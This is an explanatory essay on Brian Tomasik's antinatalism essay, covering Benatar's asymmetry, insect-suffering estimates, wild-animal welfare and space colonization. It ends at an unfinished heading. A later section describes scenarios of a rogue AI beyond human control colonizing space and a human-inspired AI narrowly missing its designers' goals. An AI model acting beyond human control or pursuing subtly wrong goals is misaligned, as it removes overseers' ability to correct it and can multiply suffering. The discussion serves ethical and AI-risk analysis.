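# Brian Tomasik's "Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists"

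## The essay and the moral view it addresses

Antinatalism is the view that having children is wrong, or at least that people should discourage it. *Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists* is a short essay by the American researcher Brian Tomasik for readers who hold some version of that view and also want to reduce the suffering of all beings that can feel. Tomasik argues that persuading other people not to have children may not reduce suffering. An extra human probably means fewer wild animals, whose lives Tomasik thinks are mostly bad. The largest amounts of suffering may also lie in the far future, where a campaign against births has uncertain effects. Tomasik still supports the antinatalist movement because its members take extreme suffering seriously.

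Tomasik writes mainly about the suffering of wild animals, insects and possible artificial minds, and co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering in the far future. The essay belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. The strictest well-known view in this family is negative utilitarianism, which holds that one should minimize total suffering. The index of Tomasik's website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, lists the essay under "Ethics" and the pieces on artificial intelligence and space colonization under "The future".

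That filing is apt, since the essay has very little about AI and never uses the term. Tomasik mentions "digital minds" (computer programs that might have experiences), lists "sentient simulations" among the ways humans might spread suffering into space, and says that colonization by "any advanced intelligence" would probably multiply the number of minds that can suffer. His views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do, are in the companion essays.

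One of those companions, Tomasik (2016), *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, helps date the essay. It derives a figure that also appears in the essay: a typical human prevents about 14 million insect-years per year, an insect-year being one insect alive for one year. The companion dates from 11 February 2016 and was last substantially updated in July 2018, so the essay's passage with the estimate is probably no older than early 2016. Magnus Vinding (2021) quotes a sentence from the essay in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, which came out in February 2021, but he revised that piece in December 2022 and could have added the quotation then. The essay's present wording therefore most likely dates from between 2016 and 2021. Its core could be older, because Tomasik revises pages after first writing them.

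### Which antinatalists?

People who don't want children are not antinatalists on Tomasik's usage unless they also think having children is wrong. Nor does the essay address everyone who does think so. Some people object to births because the planet is overcrowded, or because a particular child would grow up poor, and would drop the objection if circumstances improved. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) has a dry name for the position that there should merely be fewer births: "selective pronatalism". Tomasik writes for "ethical antinatalists", who think having children wrong whatever the circumstances. (The title has "moral" where the text has "ethical"; the readers are the same.)

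Moral antinatalists disagree about what follows from their view. Some apply it only to their own reproductive choices, while others spread the arguments but oppose coercive policies. Tomasik says the essay will mainly interest those who lean toward consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. A deontological antinatalist, whose ethics consists of duties and who believes that creating a child wrongs that child, can reply that one may not do so even to spare billions of insects from existing. The essay's calculations don't answer that objection. They are relevant to someone who opposes births because births lead to suffering, since that person has no obvious reason to consider only human suffering.

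Vinding separates two positions that such a reader may have treated as one. The first is that we should reduce suffering as much as we can for all sentient beings, and the second is that we should advocate for humans not to have children. Whether the second follows from the first depends on what happens when fewer humans exist.

### Benatar's asymmetry

Tomasik names the South African philosopher David Benatar as a prominent ethical antinatalist but does not restate Benatar's reasoning, which most of the intended readers would have known. Benatar introduced the argument in a 1997 article, "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence", and defended it more fully in the 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. The argument compares two scenarios for some possible person X, and Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), sets out the same four claims again:

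| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it |

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage in the top row, because absent pain is better than present pain. He holds that existence has no offsetting advantage in the bottom row. X's pleasures would be good for X, but if X never exists, nobody goes without them, so their absence is no worse than their presence. Never existing is therefore better in one row and worse in neither. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, even when the life is long and happy and its only pain is a single toothache.

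Benatar defends the asymmetry in the bottom row by arguing that it best explains several things people already believe. Most of us think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. It sounds odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not to refrain because the child would suffer. A parent can regret, for a suffering child's sake, having had the child, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that it was never born. We are sad about distant people in pain, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

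Benatar's asymmetry has nothing to do with the environment, unlike the case made by the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), whose supporters want people to stop breeding so that the planet can recover. Tomasik quotes an article on the views of its founder, Les Knight, in which the last humans die out peacefully after returning the Earth to something like "the Garden of Eden". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* distinguishes "philanthropic" arguments, which concern harm to the person created, from "misanthropic" arguments, which concern the harm that person goes on to do. Benatar has defended one of each, but the asymmetry is purely philanthropic. If humans learned to live without polluting, the environmental case would lose most of its force, but the asymmetry would be unaffected.

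The two cases also differ on what a good outcome would be. Benatar applies the asymmetry to every sentient being, so he would count each of the enormous number of animal births in a recovered wilderness as a harm. Knight's paradise has no human births but a great many animal births. Much of Tomasik's essay stems from this difference.

### An objection that grants the four claims

Most of Benatar's critics dispute one of the four judgments in the table. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four but denies that Benatar's conclusion follows from them.

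Draper considers a possible person, Jane Doe, who would have some pain in life but far more pleasure. On Draper's account, Jane's pain is bad unconditionally, whereas her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. This explains all four of Benatar's claims, but it means that the standard for ranking the two outcomes depends on which outcome is actual. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Jane's life would contain 100 units of pleasure and 10 of pain. By the standard that applies if she exists, her life scores +90, compared with zero for never existing. By the standard that applies if she never exists, the pleasure counts for nothing but the pain still counts, so her life scores −10, compared with zero. The rankings conflict, and Draper sees no rational ground for favoring either standard while both outcomes remain possible. Jane's happy life and her never existing are then incomparable,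 meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Benatar gets a definite verdict only by ranking the outcomes by the badness of pain, the one standard they share.

Draper's method handles miserable lives well. If we swap the numbers, so that pain is 100 and pleasure is 10, the life is worse than nonexistence on both standards (−90 and −100). We can therefore still believe it is wrong to create people who will be miserable, without having to believe that every birth is a harm.

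Benatar's best answer is one he had already given in 2012 to another critic, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. Benatar wrote that once we accept the asymmetry, it makes no sense to judge the absent pleasure of someone who never exists by the standard we use for an existing person who lacks pleasure. Draper's first ranking seems to do this. Benatar could add that Draper chooses between the two methods partly by appealing to the common-sense judgment that a very good life is not worse than no life, which is the judgment in dispute.

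The answer has some force, but I doubt many readers would find it enough to support a conclusion as strong as Benatar's. Benatar defends the claim that absent pain is better than present pain by referring to the interests of the person who would exist. If we also consider that person's interests in the case of pleasure, existence seems to have something in its favor. The asymmetry rules out this second comparison, and Draper argues that it does so only if we suppose the person never exists.

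### Most people are glad to exist

Tomasik does not need to take a side in this dispute, because the defense of antinatalism in the essay's appendix rests on a different premise. The appendix considers the objection that most people are glad to exist, even those who have had intense pain. According to this objection, it is unjustified to prevent all births for the sake of a tiny minority who wish they had never been born, especially when members of that minority can kill themselves.

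Benatar would answer that the gladness is largely a mistake. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune and compare themselves with their neighbors, so their cheerful reports are poor evidence of how well their lives go. The philosopher David DeGrazia replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that the fact that so many people are glad to be alive may itself be evidence that they are not deluded.

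Tomasik accepts that people may be glad to be alive, but replies that many of us think it wrong to force involuntary suffering on some people in order to make others happy, and that "the roulette of birth" does this. Some babies die painfully within days, and some people have unbearable depression all their lives. No one can identify these lives beforehand, so a policy of having children will create some of them. Tomasik considers our world worse than Omelas, the city in Ursula K. Le Guin's short story whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Our world has vast numbers of such children, Tomasik says, and the rest of us get only "mediocre-to-good lives" in return.

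The comparison with Omelas is inexact because the child's misery there is the means by which everyone else prospers, while a baby's death from a birth defect does nothing for happy babies and is a foreseen side effect of letting people have children. We tolerate other foreseen side effects, such as traffic deaths, which few of us would ban driving to prevent. But the people at risk on the roads mostly benefit from them as well, while a newborn who dies in pain had no share in the benefits of being alive. This is Tomasik's strongest example. It also answers the suggestion that the unlucky can always end their lives, since a newborn can't choose to do so. For adults, Tomasik answers that suicide is "a frightful and often painful exit strategy" and too much to ask for the sake of other people's good lives.

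The reply is weaker on numbers. Tomasik cites a figure of more than 15 million American adults, about 6.7 percent, with major depressive disorder in a given year, and supposes that a "non-trivial fraction" of them probably wish they had never been born. But many of these people recover, and the figure doesn't measure how many would rather not have existed. Tomasik offers no survey that does. The argument from Omelas doesn't depend on the figure. People who think happiness for some can't justify agony for another will object even when the victims are few, while those who disagree will also need to know how much happiness there is to weigh against the suffering. Tomasik concedes this by saying that one's judgment here depends on moral intuitions.

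The essay's moral premise is weaker than Benatar's and easier to accept. It requires only that extreme suffering is bad enough to outweigh the good lives that come with it. A reader can believe this and still think Jane Doe's life would have been fine. The premise also does not settle what anyone should do, because births are not the only source of extreme suffering.

### How the verdict on having children changes

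Tomasik's verdict on having children changes several times as the essay considers more beings. If only near-term human lives count, discouraging births looks reasonable, since a few people will listen and some children will be spared terrible lives. Farmed animals strengthen the case, because most children grow up to eat them. Wild animals reverse it if humans reduce wild populations, above all of insects, because fewer humans could then mean more suffering. Space colonization may reverse it again, because a larger population would plausibly develop the technology sooner and could spread suffering far beyond Earth. Tomasik then suggests that the colonizers' values matter more than when they leave, and that antinatalists' own children would probably care more than average about suffering, which is a reason for antinatalists to have children. But raising children takes time and money that an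 active campaigner could spend on reducing suffering directly, and Tomasik thinks losing that time and money probably outweighs the children's other long-run effects. Tomasik admits that the net effect of having children on all future suffering is "extremely difficult to calculate".

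## Does another human birth increase or reduce animal suffering?

By the essay's count, a typical American eats at least 25 land animals a year and many times that number of aquatic animals. Over an average 79-year life, that is about 2,000 land animals. A child raised vegan may not stay vegan, and even vegans cause the deaths of several mammals a year through crop farming and road traffic.

But people also clear forests and build on the land, which usually leaves it supporting fewer wild animals. If most of the animals that are never born as a result would have had bad lives, preventing those lives counts in favor of a person's existence.

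For mammals and birds, the suffering that farming adds roughly cancels the suffering prevented by having fewer wild animals. Tomasik supposes that there are 500 billion wild mammals and birds and that humans have reduced their numbers by about 10 percent, or some 50 billion animals. About 24 billion farm animals are alive at any time. If each suffers twice as much as a wild animal, farming adds as much suffering as 48 billion wild animals would. The 500 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten and the doubling is a guess, so this comparison is weak evidence, and the essay's reversal depends on insects instead.

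### The calculation

Tomasik starts from an old estimate that 10¹⁸ insects are alive at any time and assumes that humans have reduced their number by 10 percent:

10¹⁸ × 0.1 = 10¹⁷ insect-years prevented per year

10¹⁷ ÷ 7 billion people ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ insect-years per person per year

The essay then assumes about 10 deaths per insect-year, which implies that an average insect lives for about five weeks. For an American who lives 79 years:

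1.4 × 10⁷ × 10 × 79 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰

One American birth may therefore prevent 11 billion insects from living and dying. The essay treats this as a minimum, since people in rich countries probably affect the environment more than the average person does.

The result is proportional to the assumed decline, so even a 1 percent decline gives 1.1 billion insects, and the direction of the effect stays the same. A rise in soil animals could reverse it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the soil holds about 10¹⁹ arthropods, mostly mites and springtails, which is ten times Tomasik's figure for insects. The table assumes that these animals die at the same rate as insects and matter equally.

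| Assumed human impact | Change in animals alive | Effect of one American life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer insects | −10¹⁷ | 11 billion fewer |
| 1% fewer insects | −10¹⁶ | 1.1 billion fewer |
| 10% fewer insects, 1% more soil arthropods | 0 | none |
| 10% fewer insects, 2% more soil arthropods | +10¹⁷ | 11 billion more |

Nematodes, which are tiny worms, are even more numerous. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate that the top 15 centimeters of soil contain 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them, so an increase of 0.023 percent would equal the number of missing insects. These increases are hypothetical. Cropland seems to hold fewer soil arthropods than forest, which suggests that farming reduces their number, but it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the number of nematodes.

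### Evidence for the 10 percent decline

Tomasik's 10 percent is deliberately much lower than the reported declines in animal populations. In 2014 the conservation group WWF's Living Planet Index showed vertebrate populations at about half their level of 40 years earlier. Dirzo and colleagues (2014) reported a 45 percent fall in a similar index for invertebrates. Tomasik suspects that such indexes overstate the loss, partly because they average the percentage changes of separate populations. He borrows an example from the science journalist Ed Yong, in which 5,000 lions fall to 4,500, 500 tigers to 100 and 50 bears to 5. The average decline is 60 percent, but the total number of animals falls by only 17 percent. An index that follows a fixed set of species can also leave out the species that replace them.

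The best-known insect data come from the Krefeld Entomological Society, whose members set tent-like Malaise traps in German nature reserves. The mass of insects caught in one reserve fell by 78 percent between 1989 and 2013. For the wider dataset, Crocker (2026) cites a 76 percent decline over 27 years in *Ecological dark matter*. These traps mainly catch insects that fly a meter or so above the ground, so they provide little evidence about mites and springtails. Tomasik's calculation also depends on the number of individuals, and *Are Findings of Key Insect Metrics Generalizable Across Different Taxa* notes that this number need not fall when total mass does.

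Tomasik also does a rough check using forest loss. Forests covered about 46 percent of the world's land before industrialization and cover 31 percent now. If we assume that forest holds 1.5 times as many insects per hectare as other land, this change alone would have reduced insect numbers by 6 percent. That is close to a separate estimate that changes in land cover have reduced plant growth worldwide by about 5 percent.

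Newer studies mostly find declines, but at very different rates. According to Crocker, global syntheses put the average decline in land insects at about 9 percent per decade, though other researchers dispute its size. Most long-term monitoring takes place in temperate Europe and North America, while most insect species live in the tropics, where the few long records generally show declines too. *Arthropod species loss underpins biomass declines* gives yearly losses of arthropod biomass of 5.1 percent in one German research program, the Jena Experiment, and 0.5 percent in another, the Biodiversity Exploratories. Earlier work in the two programs had reported about 7 percent. Neither program's rate is a sound basis for a global estimate, since the two differ tenfold within one country.

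Some recent work finds no overall fall in insect numbers. Tielens, Stepanian and Kelly (2025), in *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects*, used noon scans from 140 American weather radars to estimate how many insects were in the air from 2012 to 2021. Numbers rose in some places and fell in others, with larger falls where winters had warmed, but there was no net decline across the continent. The radars miss insects that stay near the ground, and ten years is a short period. A large loss could also have come earlier. Neff, Bollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Ninety-year trends reveal sharpest insect declines in the mid-twentieth century*, place the worst of the decline decades before the radar record begins. *Cinderella Biodiversity* reports that little-recorded flying insects and ballooning spiders increased over three decades of monitoring.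 This fits Tomasik's suspicion that the insects people like to count may not represent the rest.

A 10 percent fall in flying insects seems a cautious estimate for the regions that scientists have monitored well. The evidence is much weaker for soil animals, which make up most of the total.

### The average person and the next person

Tomasik's figure of 14 million insect-years is an average, calculated by dividing the whole decline by the number of people alive. A couple deciding whether to have a child needs to know how much one more person would add to that decline. The extra person's food might come from newly cleared land or from higher yields on existing farms, and only clearing land takes habitat from wild animals.

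Tomasik examines this question using a 2013 study in which Krausmann and colleagues reconstructed plant growth on land, measured in billions of tons of carbon a year. He uses 52 for a world without people. Actual growth was 49 in 1910 and 55 in 2005, and the study attributes the rise mainly to extra carbon dioxide in the air, which helps plants grow. Without that boost, Tomasik calculates, the 2005 figure would have been about 48. On these numbers, the first one or two billion people reduced annual plant growth by 3 billion tons of carbon, and the next five or six billion people reduced it by only 1 billion more. An additional person would then have about a third of the average effect, which would lower the 11 billion insects to under 4 billion. The timing that Neff and colleagues report also suggests a below-average effect, since the world had fewer than half as many people in the mid-twentieth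 century as it has now.

If we include the effect of carbon dioxide, plants on land now grow slightly more than they would in Tomasik's world without people. Humans harvest part of this growth, but much of the harvest still feeds small animals, as crop roots, dung or rotting wood. Tomasik concludes that humanity may have slightly reduced or slightly increased the food available to them. This doubt about the direction of the effect damages the essay's argument more than any dispute over whether the decline is 10 percent or 5, because it comes from a measure that covers soil animals as well as the insects caught in traps.

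### Brains, bodies and sentience

Whether insects outweigh farm animals depends on how much each animal counts. Tomasik first weights animals by their number of neurons, so a chicken counts as much as 10,000 insects and a cow as much as 100,000. He generously assumes that, apart from the difference in brain size, farm animals suffer five times as much per year as wild insects. The world's poultry then count as much as 10¹⁵ insects, and its other livestock as much as about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Their total is roughly a thirtieth of the 10¹⁷ insects that humans prevent, so the insects would still outweigh the farm animals if the decline in insects were only 1 percent.

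Weighting by body mass gives a different answer. An average cow weighs about 140 kilograms and a typical insect about 3 milligrams, so a cow counts the same as about 50 million insects. The world's 1.4 billion cattle are equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁶ insects, which nearly cancels the benefit even before counting pigs, sheep or chickens. Tomasik assumes here that cattle and insects suffer equally for their size. If he had kept the factor of five, cattle alone would outweigh the insects by more than three to one. He rejects weighting by mass because he thinks an insect should count for more than its body mass implies.

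Insects may also feel nothing. The behavioral evidence is hard to interpret. Some praying mantises go on feeding or mating despite severe injuries, but *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* points out that they could just as easily be suppressing pain as lacking it. Tomasik's essay replies that the numbers remain extremely important even if an insect matters several orders of magnitude less than a human. On his figures, one American life prevents about 1.1 billion insect-years. If an insect-year counts for a millionth of a human year and there is a 10 percent chance that insects are sentient, preventing them is worth 110 human years. With a weight of one hundred-millionth, it is worth about one. The reply therefore holds for a range of low weights, but not for every weight a reasonable person might choose.

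### Do wild animals suffer more than they enjoy?

Preventing insects from existing is a benefit only if their lives would be bad. The usual argument that they would be bad starts from how insects reproduce. Many species, which biologists call r-strategists, produce hundreds or thousands of young. Their populations can stay stable only if nearly all of the young die early, often from hunger or predation.

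In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive the predominance of suffering from evolutionary theory. In Ng's model, an animal that reproduces has enjoyment E, an animal that fails has suffering S, and there are n failures for each success. Both feelings use up biological resources. If E costs x and S costs y, natural selection maximizes E + S within a fixed budget:

x + ny = M

Suffering has to be supplied n times, once for each failure, so selection favors less of it per failure. At the optimum, nE′(x) = S′(y), where the primes denote the extra feeling produced by one more unit of resources. Ng assumed that each added unit produces less extra feeling than the last, and inferred that total suffering, nS, must exceed enjoyment, E.

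Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose that feeling grows with the 3/4 power of the resources spent. Then E = n³S, and with ten failures for each success, total enjoyment is 100 times total suffering. If feeling instead grows with the 1/3 power, total suffering is about three times total enjoyment. If it grows with the square root, the two totals are equal. Nobody knows the true curve, so the model can't settle which total is greater. If the curve is logarithmic, which Groff and Ng find plausible, the balance may shift further toward suffering in animals with more intense experiences. That is a problem for Tomasik's calculation if insects have only faint experiences.

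The correction doesn't imply that frequent suffering must be mild. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* grants that an adult mayfly, which lives for a day or two, may have little use for pain. But a baby sea turtle that survives will need its limbs for decades, so feeling injuries is useful to it even though most of its siblings die young. Hunger can't fade just because it is common, or the animal would stop looking for food.

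When Groff summarized the correction online, Tomasik replied that he had never considered Ng's proof more than an extremely weak argument. He prefers to watch videos of wild animals, read about their lives and form a subjective judgment, though he admits that this makes it easy to project human feelings onto them. He also thinks that most of the disagreement is about values. He finds it obvious that suffering dominates in nature because he believes that pleasure in other beings, or at other moments, cannot outweigh unbearable suffering.

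Someone who shares that value needs only to believe that some insects suffer unbearably, but everyone else needs evidence about the balance of good and bad in wild animals' lives, and that evidence is scarce. *The Value of Wild Nature* (2021), by the philosopher Clare Palmer, calls for far more evidence before anyone concludes that most wild lives are terrible. *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* goes further and doubts that anyone can show whether the balance is positive or negative, because we have no way to compare, say, hours of grazing with five minutes of being eaten alive.

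### Effects over a million years

Tomasik's calculation assumes that a year of human existence lowers insect numbers for a year. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, considers later effects. Extinctions can disrupt ecosystems for a very long time; plankton communities were unstable for 1.8 million years after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs. But the survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small, fast-breeding animals, and a warmer climate may eventually support more insects, both of which could increase suffering. The blogger expects the loss of productivity to matter more than either, and puts the chance that humans reduce animal suffering in the long run at about 65 percent.

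The post then assumes that people now alive will reduce insect numbers by 1 percent for a million years, which prevents 10²² insect-years. It infers that each of us might prevent 5 quadrillion insects. But 10²² divided among 8 billion people is about 1.25 trillion insect-years each, or 12.5 trillion insects at ten deaths per insect-year, which is one 400th of the post's figure. The 1 percent is also only an assumption, and much of the fossil evidence concerns the number of species. Losing many rare species need not reduce the number of animals by much. Even the 65 percent seems generous when applied to one extra birth, especially because a larger population might also bring AGI sooner.

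### Johannsen's objection

Clearing land also kills the animals already living there. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, argues that people should generally encourage habitat loss because most wild animals have more bad experiences than good. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen, in *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, rejects deliberate habitat destruction even if nature contains more suffering than happiness. Johannsen thinks animals who reach maturity probably have lives worth living, and that we have strong duties not to kill them.

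Johannsen accepts that these duties have limits, and that killing can be justified when it is necessary to prevent a far greater harm of a comparable kind. He admits that there may be enough future animals to make the harm that great, but denies that the killing is necessary. Gene drives, a technique for spreading an engineered trait through a wild population, could dull pain during the first weeks of life, when most r-strategists die. Scientists have already bred mice that suffer less from pain. But Tomasik's figures are almost entirely about insects, which are very different from mice.

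The objection applies less directly to having children. Parents don't set out to destroy habitat, and someone who declines to campaign against births isn't killing any animals. The objection applies most clearly to a person who wants more births in order to reduce wild habitat.

Johannsen also argues, independently of any theory of duties, that ordinary habitat loss doesn't reliably reduce the number of r-strategists, because many are adaptable generalists and some become more common when people disturb the land. Only destruction that greatly reduces plant growth, such as turning land into desert, reliably reduces their numbers. If that is right, the amount of land a person takes over is a poor guide to how many insects that person prevents from existing.

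## Forecasts about space colonization, AI and extinction

Multicellular life on Earth has perhaps 800 million years left. If humans kept wild populations down for all that time, someone who shares Tomasik's view of nature would have a reason to want humanity to survive. The essay quotes a more hopeful version of this idea, in which a spacefaring civilization sends invisible quadcopters to give palliative care to nearly every dying animal on Earth.

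Tomasik rejects this case for survival because he expects humanity's effect to change direction once it leaves Earth. Humans reduce animal numbers here by taking over land that is full of life, but most of the galaxy seems to be empty, so settlers there would mainly add minds. He compares wild animals on one planet for 800 million years with sentient minds on "~billions of planets for ~trillions of years". Taking the low end of each range:

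10⁹ planets × 10¹² years = 10²¹ planet-years

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹²

The colonized future is more than a trillion times larger than the future of Earth's wildlife. If each settled planet held as much suffering as Earth does, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of colonization on this scale would carry about as much expected suffering as all of Earth's remaining wildlife. Tomasik guesses that someone will keep developing the technology whatever its critics do, so his argument doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, a kind of reasoning many people distrust. It is easier to challenge his argument on whether colonization would increase suffering at all.

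### Timing, quality and antinatalists' children

If a larger population brings colonization forward, Tomasik thinks, this may matter more than any wild-animal suffering the extra people prevent.

He gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how this could be true. Suppose that adding 8 billion people would bring colonization forward by a century. Each extra person then accounts for about 0.4 seconds. If colonizers eventually fill a billion planets, and natural causes determine when it all ends, those 0.4 seconds add about 12 planet-years. With as many insects per planet as on Earth, that is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ insect-years, or roughly ten billion times the number that one American life might prevent. The example assumes that the speed of colonization depends on human researchers. A child born now needs at least two decades to become a researcher, and if AI does most research by then, one more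 person will make much less difference.

The same figures show why Tomasik cares more about the quality of the future than its starting date. A century is one ten-billionth of a trillion years, so reducing the average suffering in a colonized future by more than that fraction would do more good than delaying colonization by a century. Tomasik therefore asks how population affects "society's degree of humaneness when it colonizes space". He thinks antinatalists would pass on their concern for suffering through genes and upbringing, so their having children might prevent more births in the far future than it causes in the next few centuries.

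This depends on the children growing up before people make the decisive choices about AI. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, gave about a 75 percent probability that human-level AI would arrive within roughly 300 years, barring major disasters. That timeline leaves room for several generations of humane descendants. But if people make the decisive choices in the next 20 years, today's newborns will have little say in them.

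A campaigner who persuades an adult doesn't have to wait for that person to grow up, which supports Tomasik's exception for very active campaigners. But this exception covers only antinatalists who, if they didn't have children, would spend the time and money they saved on reducing suffering. The argument about values implies that other antinatalists should have children, which they think is wrong.

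### How AI could multiply suffering

Space colonization could spread wild-animal suffering most directly by spreading wild animals. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) considers terraforming (making other planets habitable) and directed panspermia (deliberately seeding them with life). But terraforming would take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most. Digital minds don't need habitable planets, so computers could become a much larger source of suffering than transplanted ecosystems.

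Some of that suffering could occur in simulations. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might simulate evolution on many planets to learn what kinds of aliens it could meet. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain feeling animals, most of those animals would die young, as real ones do. The AI might also simulate wars to plan for them. Tomasik worries as well about "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that work enough like the brain's pain processes to suffer themselves. Companies or governments might keep using these subroutines for profit or power.

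Tomasik expects space colonization to increase total suffering even if colonizers set out to relieve wild animals on every planet they reached. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilization that captured much more could run vastly more computations, and total suffering could fall only if those computations contained very little of it.

All of this assumes that computer programs can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take seriously the possibility that some digital minds will be sentient, but caution that their natures may differ from ours in important ways. That makes wild animals a doubtful guide to how digital minds would feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, since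 one deadly injury can harm an animal more than any single success can help it. Designers of digital minds needn't copy this imbalance. If they could remove most suffering without losing much productivity, even slight concern for digital workers would prevent a lot of it.

### Human-controlled and rogue AI

A rogue AI, meaning one that humans don't control, might seem to end suffering by killing everything that can feel. Tomasik doubts this. Almost any goal would give an advanced AI reasons to colonize space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. Even an AI that wanted nothing but paperclips would need scientists, engineers and robots, and some of these might be able to suffer. He offers made-up scores for a typical rogue AI and for one that follows human values, with negative numbers for suffering:

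| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subroutines and robot workers | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects humans would think crazy | −10 | not scored |
| Simulations people value for their own sake | not scored | −100 |
| Wildlife, real and simulated | not scored | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | not scored | −15 |
| Ways to create more physical universe | −100 | −70 |
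| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not scored | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Human empathy would make experiments less painful, but people would also want far more simulated worlds, including violent games with conscious monsters. The difference between the totals is meaningless because every entry is a guess. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI, which leans slightly the opposite way from the totals.

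The rogue AI's score also depends on its goal. An AI whose goal was to minimize something, such as cancer, would prefer a smaller universe. Tomasik suggests that its score for creating more universe might then change from −100 to +50, bringing its total to −60. He also concedes that paperclip factories, once built, could run on simple machines with no hunger, conflict or need for intelligent workers.

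Tomasik worries that a human-inspired AI might narrowly miss its designers' goals. For example, an AI meant to create many happy simulated people might skimp on detail to save computing power and drive them mad. A paperclip maximizer is very unlikely to make this mistake because its goal doesn't involve humanlike minds. Humans can notice and fix the problem if they keep control, so the danger is greatest when designers know enough to give an AI roughly human goals but not enough to control it.

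This complicates the case for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Sotala and Gloor's (2017) *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* covers both the suffering a superintelligence might prevent and the suffering it might cause. An AI that cared about suffering could run fewer simulations and choose less painful designs. But an attempt to specify all human values at once could end in a near miss, with the values slightly wrong. A system that people can correct gives them time to find such mistakes. Alignment work therefore looks strongly positive for suffering reducers when it aims to avoid the worst failures, and closer to neutral when it doesn't.

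### The 70 percent estimate

Tomasik gives about a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, leaving aside any compromises that suffering reducers might win. He reached this estimate by judgment rather than calculation, and it doesn't count happiness. He accepts that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too, so someone could agree with the estimate and still welcome colonization.

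The other 30 percent includes what the philosopher David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", which would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Nobody has found such animals, and Tomasik thinks most alien life would probably resemble bacteria or plants. A stranger possibility is that ordinary physical processes contain suffering and that an advanced civilization could re-engineer those processes. He gives maybe a 10 percent chance that, after enough reflection, he would think suffering is that widespread.

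These possibilities matter because a 70 percent chance of more suffering doesn't imply that expected suffering would increase. If each bad outcome added one unit of suffering and each good outcome removed three, the expected change would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so colonization would reduce suffering on average. The good outcomes could be that large if suffering pervades physics.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are more hopeful about what future agents will want. They expect those agents to value either what we would value after careful reflection or things we are indifferent to, and only rarely exactly what we consider bad. Powerful agents would therefore create good things on purpose far more often than bad ones. But factory farming, which people built to get meat rather than to hurt animals, shows how much suffering indifference can cause. For someone who thinks happiness can't make up for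 extreme suffering, a civilization with mostly kind intentions could still be a disaster.

The two authors accept that colonization looks bad on strongly suffering-focused views if the universe is otherwise empty, but they say it may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Their rough estimate of this benefit assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on aims we would endorse as on opposite aims. If the ratio were 10 to 1, the expected harm would exceed the expected relief. Even well-meaning colonizers might try to help by filling more planets with life, which Tomasik does not want.

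Their extrapolation from today's world is just as sensitive. A future with colonization comes out positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight.

### Can our descendants decide?

According to the option-value argument, a person unsure about these questions might prefer to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide whether to colonize. Tomasik replies that this argument depends on those descendants doing the right thing. He thinks that if they discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

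Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree, and give an example with invented numbers. In their example, careful reflection would lead us to either a view focused on preventing bad things or a balanced view, with a 50% chance of each. Independently, either good agents or indifferent ones will control the future, also with a 50% chance of each.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| View focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10 |
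| Balanced view | −5 | +100 |

The average value of colonization is −3.75. Good agents who came to hold the first view would not colonize space, which changes the −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent agents wouldn't give up colonization for moral reasons, even though stopping would do the most good in their futures.

### If aliens would colonize instead

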